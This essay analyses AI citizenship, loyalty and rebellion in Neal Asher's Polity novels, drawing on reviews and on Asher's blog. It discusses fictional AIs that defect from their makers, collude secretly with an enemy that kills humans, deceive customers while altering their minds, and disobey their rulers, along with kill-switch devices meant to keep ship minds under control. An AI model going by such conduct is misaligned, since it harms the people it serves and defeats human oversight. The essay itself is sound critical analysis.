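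Still, removing part of a mind should require some justification. The operation was like surgery if the eighth state resembled a tumour, but if that state had wishes of its own, removing it was closer to killing, or at least to changing who Penny Royal was. Keeping Penny Royal on as an assistant, however kindly meant, also gave Amistad an interest in the result.

Amistad removes something from the machine to treat it, but treats Tombs by making him face the truth, much as it eventually did with Cormac. The Polity looked after Tombs but withheld a full cure once it realised that the Technician had altered his brain, apparently because a cure might have destroyed the information there. He stayed mad for years partly because his madness was useful. According to the blurb on PaperBackSwap's *The Technician* page, he is then pushed into "painful confrontation with the reality he has avoided",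 and SelfAwarePatterns names Amistad as the one who pushes him.

### Citizens or equipment

Sniper's career is the best evidence that a drone can leave. He gives up governing a planet, takes a body that suits him better, and goes to a region where the law barely reaches. Amistad turns up fully armed near a boys' ball game, which suggests either remarkable freedom to wander or a mission. But being allowed to leave doesn't make a drone a citizen. The United States armed forces long treated their dogs as equipment and left many behind in Vietnam. A law of 2000 let people adopt retired military dogs but gave the dogs no wages or rights.

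Whether Sniper owns his shell is less certain. A customer "takes delivery" of a new car, but an air force also takes delivery of aircraft, which don't own themselves. If Sniper paid for the shell, he must have had an income and the right to spend it. If the Polity paid, the shell might be a wage, a reward or just a new weapon for an old soldier. Hartland quotes a character describing one Charles Cymbeline as a co-owner of the *Gurnard*, the ship in *Orbus*. Private people in the Polity can evidently own at least the body that an AI lives in, though Cymbeline may own a share of the hull and none of the mind, and Gurnard could be another of the owners.

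Penny Royal's treatment is the closest these books come to punishing a machine, and it looks more like medical care than a criminal sentence. It isn't clearly a sign of lower status, because the Polity also imposed a general amnesty on Masada that covered the theocracy's torturers. Voting is even weaker evidence of a machine's status. The Polity would take over Masada only if at least 80 per cent of the population voted for it, but the voters were the planet's human inhabitants, so it is unclear whether a drone living on such a world would be counted.

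Much of the impression that the drones are citizens therefore comes from their speech, which a novelist can easily give to any character. Hobbit found that Sniper and Thirteen's swearing and bickering, in very contemporary language, destroyed his suspension of disbelief. Hartland complained that Asher's characters talk exactly as he narrates. If they're right, the drones' voices reflect Asher more than the drones themselves. Apatt, on Goodreads, noticed that Asher's drones resemble those in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Banks made his drones full citizens, so readers who come to Asher from Banks may well assume that Sniper is one too.

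## Loyalty and rebellion among AIs and humans, from 2005

Sniper leaves the Polity's service without harming anybody. In *Brass Man* (2005), several warships also leave its service, but they end up fighting a former ally. In the novels that follow, few wars have only humans on one side and only machines on the other.

### The Jack Ketch and its former allies

The ship *Jack Ketch* is Ian Cormac's ally in the hunt for Skellor. It is named after a seventeenth-century English executioner notorious for botching beheadings, and it decorates itself with execution devices, a taste Parker found disquieting. It has no human captain and carries no device for killing its mind.

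The lack of a device for killing the ship's mind probably matters more than the lack of a captain. If commanders could kill the mind whenever it disobeyed, the ship might serve them out of fear, which would be hard to tell from loyalty. The *Jack Ketch* faces no such threat. It could desert as the others do, but it fights them instead. However, the Polity can't do much to stop a ship that decides to desert.

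The other ships defect to get hold of Jain technology, regardless of the harm to the human race. The same technology tempted Skellor, who was human, so humans have this weakness too. Still, the defectors clearly want power, which is odd given Asher's view that AIs lack the human drive for it. Perhaps warships get something like that drive from makers who need them to win.

The *King of Hearts*, an attack ship that seems to have been one of the defectors, changes sides twice. According to Bookshare's *Polity Agent* page (2016), it is a renegade in that novel when it meets "something very nasty" outside the Polity. It then rescues Cormac and a few others from a disaster that kills many of his friends. In the opening chapter of *Line War* (2008), the AI Jerusalem has the ship refitted and assigns it to Cormac's next mission. Cormac doesn't trust the ship at all, and supposes that Jerusalem is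 giving it a chance to prove itself.

Earth Central gives a similar chance to a human, John Stanton, a mercenary who worked for the Separatist Arian Pelter in *Gridlinked*. The AI lets him go and seems to have judged him by what he had become, as a good parole board would. But a parole board follows rules and answers to somebody, while Stanton's freedom depended on one mind's opinion of him. He would have had nobody to appeal to if that opinion had been worse.

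### Erebus and Earth Central

By *Polity Agent* (2006) and *Line War*, the rebellion has grown from a few ships to tens of thousands. Its leader is Erebus, once the mind of the dreadnought *Trafalgar*, which deserted after the war against the prador. On his blog, The Skinner, Asher describes drones and warships that "have developed contempt for humanity" and are especially dangerous when they get hold of Jain technology. They are veterans without a war, as Sniper was before he found other work.

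Erebus has fused itself with Jain technology and other AIs into a single mind. One reviewer on LibraryThing's *Line War* page says that it took many volunteers out of the Polity, along with some unwilling AIs. An AI that Erebus absorbs loses more of its independence than the Polity ever took, so Erebus is a poor liberator. Erebus doesn't fully control even its own mind. Mark, on Goodreads, describes a "ghost" inside it called Fiddler Randal, who recruits Orlandine and the now saner Mr Crane to help destroy Erebus.

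According to Jon Courtenay Grimwood in GamesRadar+'s *BOOK REVIEW Line War*, Erebus means to win the war against humans once and for all. Its first target in *Line War* is a puzzling one, the farming world of Klurhammon, which has two million people. When one of Erebus's ships arrives, Earth Central tells the AI that governs the planet, also called Klurhammon, to leave at once. The AI could shoot itself into space with a rail gun, but it replies that it had understood its world to be "of no tactical importance" and says it will stay and do what it can for the people there. Its weapons achieve nothing, but it warns the survivors before it dies with about 50,000 people in the first strike.

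This AI disobeys the Polity's ruler out of loyalty to the humans it governs, so loyalty to the ruler and loyalty to those humans can conflict. Its remark about tactical importance sounds like a rebuke to a superior that had judged them not worth saving.

The ground fighting is just as mixed. Jain technology takes over burned human survivors and sends them through the ruins to kill other humans. Cormac is the only human on the team he takes to investigate. The others are an android, a reptilian "dracoman" made by the alien Dragon, and Arach, a spider-shaped drone who asks eagerly whether there is going to be violence.

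By then Cormac has begun to doubt his own side. He thinks minds so much cleverer than his should be hunting Erebus, but they only react to it. When he asks Jerusalem for an assessment, it admits that the AIs are "puzzled". Markus (2013), in *Neal Asher - Line War*, also notes that the response seems too little, too late to several observers.

The explanation comes at the end, when, according to Bookstooge on LibraryThing, the ruling AI turns out to have colluded with Erebus from the time Erebus first found Jain nodes, the objects from which Jain technology spreads. It justified this by saying that humanity was stagnating. Cormac kills it, and one of its subminds takes over, knowing that he may come back. Bookstooge calls the dead AI both ECS, which is the name of its security service, and "the Head Honcho AI", which can only mean Earth Central. Another reader on the same page likes the idea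 that Cormac is now the bogeyman who keeps Earth Central honest.

Cormac had noticed that more Polity citizens were choosing to have their brains augmented after disasters. The figure had been about 46 per cent for years, but it rose after a disaster on the world of Samarkand. It reached 62 per cent in Cormac's part of the Polity after a Jain outbreak led to the destruction of a city complex on another world. If Earth Central wanted danger to push people into changing themselves, the plan was working. But Cormac thinks people are doing it because they are scared, and people seeking protection isn't clear evidence that their civilisation has stopped stagnating.

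Grimwood thinks the novel is about whether a civilisation that resists becoming something else destroys itself anyway. Even if it does, Earth Central's argument has a gap, which a minor episode in the same chapter helps to show. The AI of the cargo ship *Lubeck* accelerates away from Erebus's vessel, knowing that the acceleration will kill some of the crew, because staying could kill them all. It hasn't created the danger, and when it decides, running gives every crew member a better chance of surviving. Earth Central helped to create the danger, and the dead of Klurhammon gain nothing from a livelier human race and were never asked whether they minded stagnating.

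Cormac responds by executing Earth Central without a trial. In his defence, no higher court could have tried it. His solution is still shaky. The old ruler made the mind that replaces it, so the new ruler may well share the values that led to the collusion. The public apparently never finds out how much it nearly lost. And the only check on the government is now one man with extraordinary abilities, who answers to nobody. It may be unfair to judge Asher too strictly on constitutional design, since Mark quotes him as saying that his main aim was "a twist and no deus ex machina ... and lots of explosions".

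### The Separatists' case

The Separatists in the Cormac novels are mostly terrorists, so readers rarely see the best version of their argument for secession, which doesn't depend on the AIs being cruel. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave couldn't stop it. Publishers Weekly describes humans in the Polity as having "considerable freedom" while enormously powerful AIs make all the important decisions, and Pettit's slave might describe life under a kind master in the same way.

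The people of Klurhammon liked their small society and didn't want a runcible gateway bringing in outsiders. Asher writes that "It was not their decision to make." The Polity installed the gateway anyway, along with the AI that became their governor. The expected crowds never came, profits from exports rose and the objections died away.

The AIs were right about what the gateway would do, and many governments build roads and power lines over local objections. But the gateway also brought the islanders a governor they hadn't chosen, even if they got used to it. Judging by the vote it required on Masada, the Polity cares a good deal about consent when a world joins, but much less afterwards.

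Earth Central's collusion with Erebus supports the Separatists' case far more strongly. Anyone who had warned that the chief AI would sacrifice human worlds for its own purpose would have been right, though most people in the Polity would have thought them paranoid. The plot doesn't support the further claim that AIs as such are the enemy. Klurhammon's governor died for its people, and a largely non-human team helped Cormac investigate the attack.

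Secession would not have been much protection either. Erebus attacks a quiet world that keeps to itself, and an independent one would have had even less help. The Separatists' best demand would have been for a lawful way to remove Earth Central. Instead, they have mostly used bombs and killers like Pelter, which makes it easy for the AIs to treat the whole question as a police matter.

### Penny Royal

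The *Transformation* trilogy (2015–2017), which began with *Dark Intelligence*, is about a single rebel, Penny Royal. The Register's *Dark Intelligence Review* (2015) describes Penny Royal as one of the minds the Polity created during its long war with the prador. The Polity was losing that war until it began building ships in enormous factory stations, so Penny Royal's makers needed weapons and were working in a hurry.

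According to the blurb in The Cult of Me's *Book Review* (2016), Penny Royal was the mind of a rescue ship sent to help troops whom the prador had surrounded. It "turned rogue" and wiped out friendly forces, killing Thorvald Spear, who comes back a century later wanting revenge. In Asher's more sympathetic account on The Skinner, "orders no soldier should be forced to obey" drove Penny Royal insane and broke it into a swarm of minds. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless its commanders ordered the massacre or their orders led to it. Calling Penny Royal "rogue" would then suit those commanders, because it puts all the blame on the machine.

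Under the Nuremberg principles of 1950, a superior's order doesn't relieve someone of responsibility under international law if a moral choice was in fact possible. Asher's word "forced" suggests that Penny Royal may not have had one. Other ships probably carried the device that the *Jack Ketch* lacks, or its absence would hardly be worth mentioning. A mind that must obey or die is in a much worse position to refuse than the *Jack Ketch* is. Even so, many people would say that a soldier should die rather than massacre his own side, so the threat would reduce Penny Royal's guilt without removing it.

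The commanders are at fault in either case, since they gave the orders, and Asher condemns them in his own voice. The makers' share of the blame is less obvious. An order could drive Penny Royal mad only if Penny Royal cared about what the order would do, so the makers had evidently built something with a conscience and then handed it to people who needed it not to have one. A mind that cared less would have been less likely to go mad, but hardly less dangerous to others.

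None of this excuses what Penny Royal does after the war, when nobody is giving it orders. It sells people transformations into their ideal selves, and the results are grotesque. Isobel Satomi, a crime boss who wants power and protection, gets both and then starts turning into a monstrous predator. *Russell Letson Reviews War Bodies by Neal Asher* (2023) describes the customers as "unwary bad actors". But whatever Satomi had done to other people, Penny Royal hid from her that she would become a predator, which makes the transformation a fraud as well as an assault. Penny Royal's best defence is that it was still insane, and Amistad's later operation on its mind gives that some support.

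Asher says only that it "might be atoning". SelfAwarePatterns' *Dark Diamond* (2025) says that it seemed to reform and right many of its wrongs before it entered a black hole to transcend the universe. Atonement usually takes remorse, some repair of the damage and a change in behaviour. A murderer in the real world can't bring the victim back, but one in the Polity may be able to, since Spear returned after a century of death.

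However, Spear owes his return to a jeweller's window and the Polity's AIs rather than to Penny Royal, and nobody can give him back the century he lost. Penny Royal also decides for itself what it owes, then leaves the universe, so its victims can't dispute the decision. It may have been sincere, but few criminals get to decide how they will make amends.

### The Brockle and the Polity's justice

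The Brockle, the forensic AI that hunts Penny Royal, examines criminals but is a murderer itself, so it is in no position to judge Penny Royal. A human detective who had committed murder would expect at least to lose the job. The Brockle could be the best example of Dr Sylac's complaint that the Polity spares useful killers.

Other offenders also do well. Bookstooge says Orlandine committed murder to get a Jain node. In *The Soldier* (2018) she officially oversees the weapons platforms and drones that guard a huge concentration of Jain technology around a dead star. Letson adds that she also has a much riskier unofficial project there. The *King of Hearts* gets a refit and a mission. On the planet Cull, survey teams keep well away from Mr Crane. His companion Vulture, a former ship's AI who now lives in the body of a bird, thinks they do so because Crane gave the Polity a Jain node when it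 asked for one and because it would be unwise to annoy him.

The Polity's leniency extends beyond AIs, since Orlandine is half human and Stanton is fully human. It seems to consider how useful an offender still is and how much trouble punishment would cause. This has some merit, as Orlandine probably saves more lives guarding Jain technology than she would in storage. But warships and forensic AIs are nearly always useful and dangerous, while ordinary humans seldom are, so even a rule that doesn't mention machines would favour them. Earth Central, the most useful mind of all, escapes justice until Cormac kills it.

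### Harder rulers than the Culture's

*War Bodies* (2023) returns to the war against the prador and tests the AIs' methods harder. The Cyberats of Founder's World are a long-isolated people who hate AIs but replace as much of their own bodies as they can with machinery. Some keep so little flesh that they plug what remains into robotic war machines. They evidently object to being ruled by machines rather than to machinery itself.

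The Polity's AIs rediscover this world and work to undermine its government, because they want a Cyberat army to drive the prador off another planet. Letson describes the ruling group as more interested in keeping power than in Cyberat doctrine, so its fall may be no great loss, but the AIs aren't acting for the Cyberats' sake. They guide a young man, Piper, until he can lead the army, and by then he has complete control of his soldiers' behaviour and loyalty. He worries about how much of their freedom he may take away and how many of their lives he may sacrifice. He is right to worry, because soldiers who can't refuse him are no more loyal than the young prador whose parents enslave them.

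*Line War* has a gentler version of the same problem. Grimwood mentions a "morality virus" that makes psychopathic Golem turn their weapons down to stun. The Golem deserve no more credit for their mercy than Asimov's robots do.

Letson, who has followed the Polity novels for about two decades, at first thought they resembled Iain M. Banks's Culture books, in which AIs also run a rich, peaceful interstellar civilisation. He came to find Asher's universe darker and bleaker than Banks's, "which is saying something". He also finds its ruling AIs troublingly ruthless and morally flexible, especially in a war of survival against an enemy like the prador. The Cult of Me likewise considers the resemblance to the Culture superficial and the Polity more brutal.

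In Banks's *Excession* (1996), some of the AIs conspire to provoke a cruel neighbouring species, the Affront, into a war that the Culture is sure to win. This is uncomfortably close to what Earth Central does with Erebus, but the conspirators want to stop the Affront's cruelty, while Earth Central helps an enemy that kills the Polity's own citizens. The Culture also lets its dissenters leave. A whole faction that objects to its war against the Idirans breaks away peacefully, which is roughly what the Separatists want.

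Asher's AIs seem more compromised as rulers than the Culture's. The prador threat excuses some of this, since a government facing extermination has fewer clean choices than the Culture usually has. That defence can apply to *War Bodies*, but not to Earth Central's deal with Erebus, which it made after the prador war because it thought humans were getting stale.

*Dark Diamond* (2025) deals with some of the consequences. Cormac has become a sort of watchdog over the Polity's AIs, and he forms a team partly to keep them from exploiting Captain Blite, who owns a black diamond that Penny Royal left him. Whenever Blite dies, the diamond winds time back until he finds a way to survive. An AI called Straeger, which Pan Macmillan calls ruthless, wants the diamond's power. SelfAwarePatterns doubts that a society with AIs like these is a utopia, although Asher has called it one.

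The diamond also makes Penny Royal's reform look less complete. It somehow keeps the Polity's AIs from being curious about it, and it apparently forces a woman who steals it to bring it back. Blite benefits, but Penny Royal is still interfering with other people's minds without asking them, much the same fault as before on a smaller scale.

In the sequel, *Dark Agent*, Straeger raises an army of altered prador to start a galactic war. According to Neal Asher's site, the Polity's ruling AI and the Prador Kingdom form an uneasy alliance against Straeger. The prador can't stand artificial minds and have never built any, but they now have to trust the Polity's AI to help them fight Straeger, which is also an AI.
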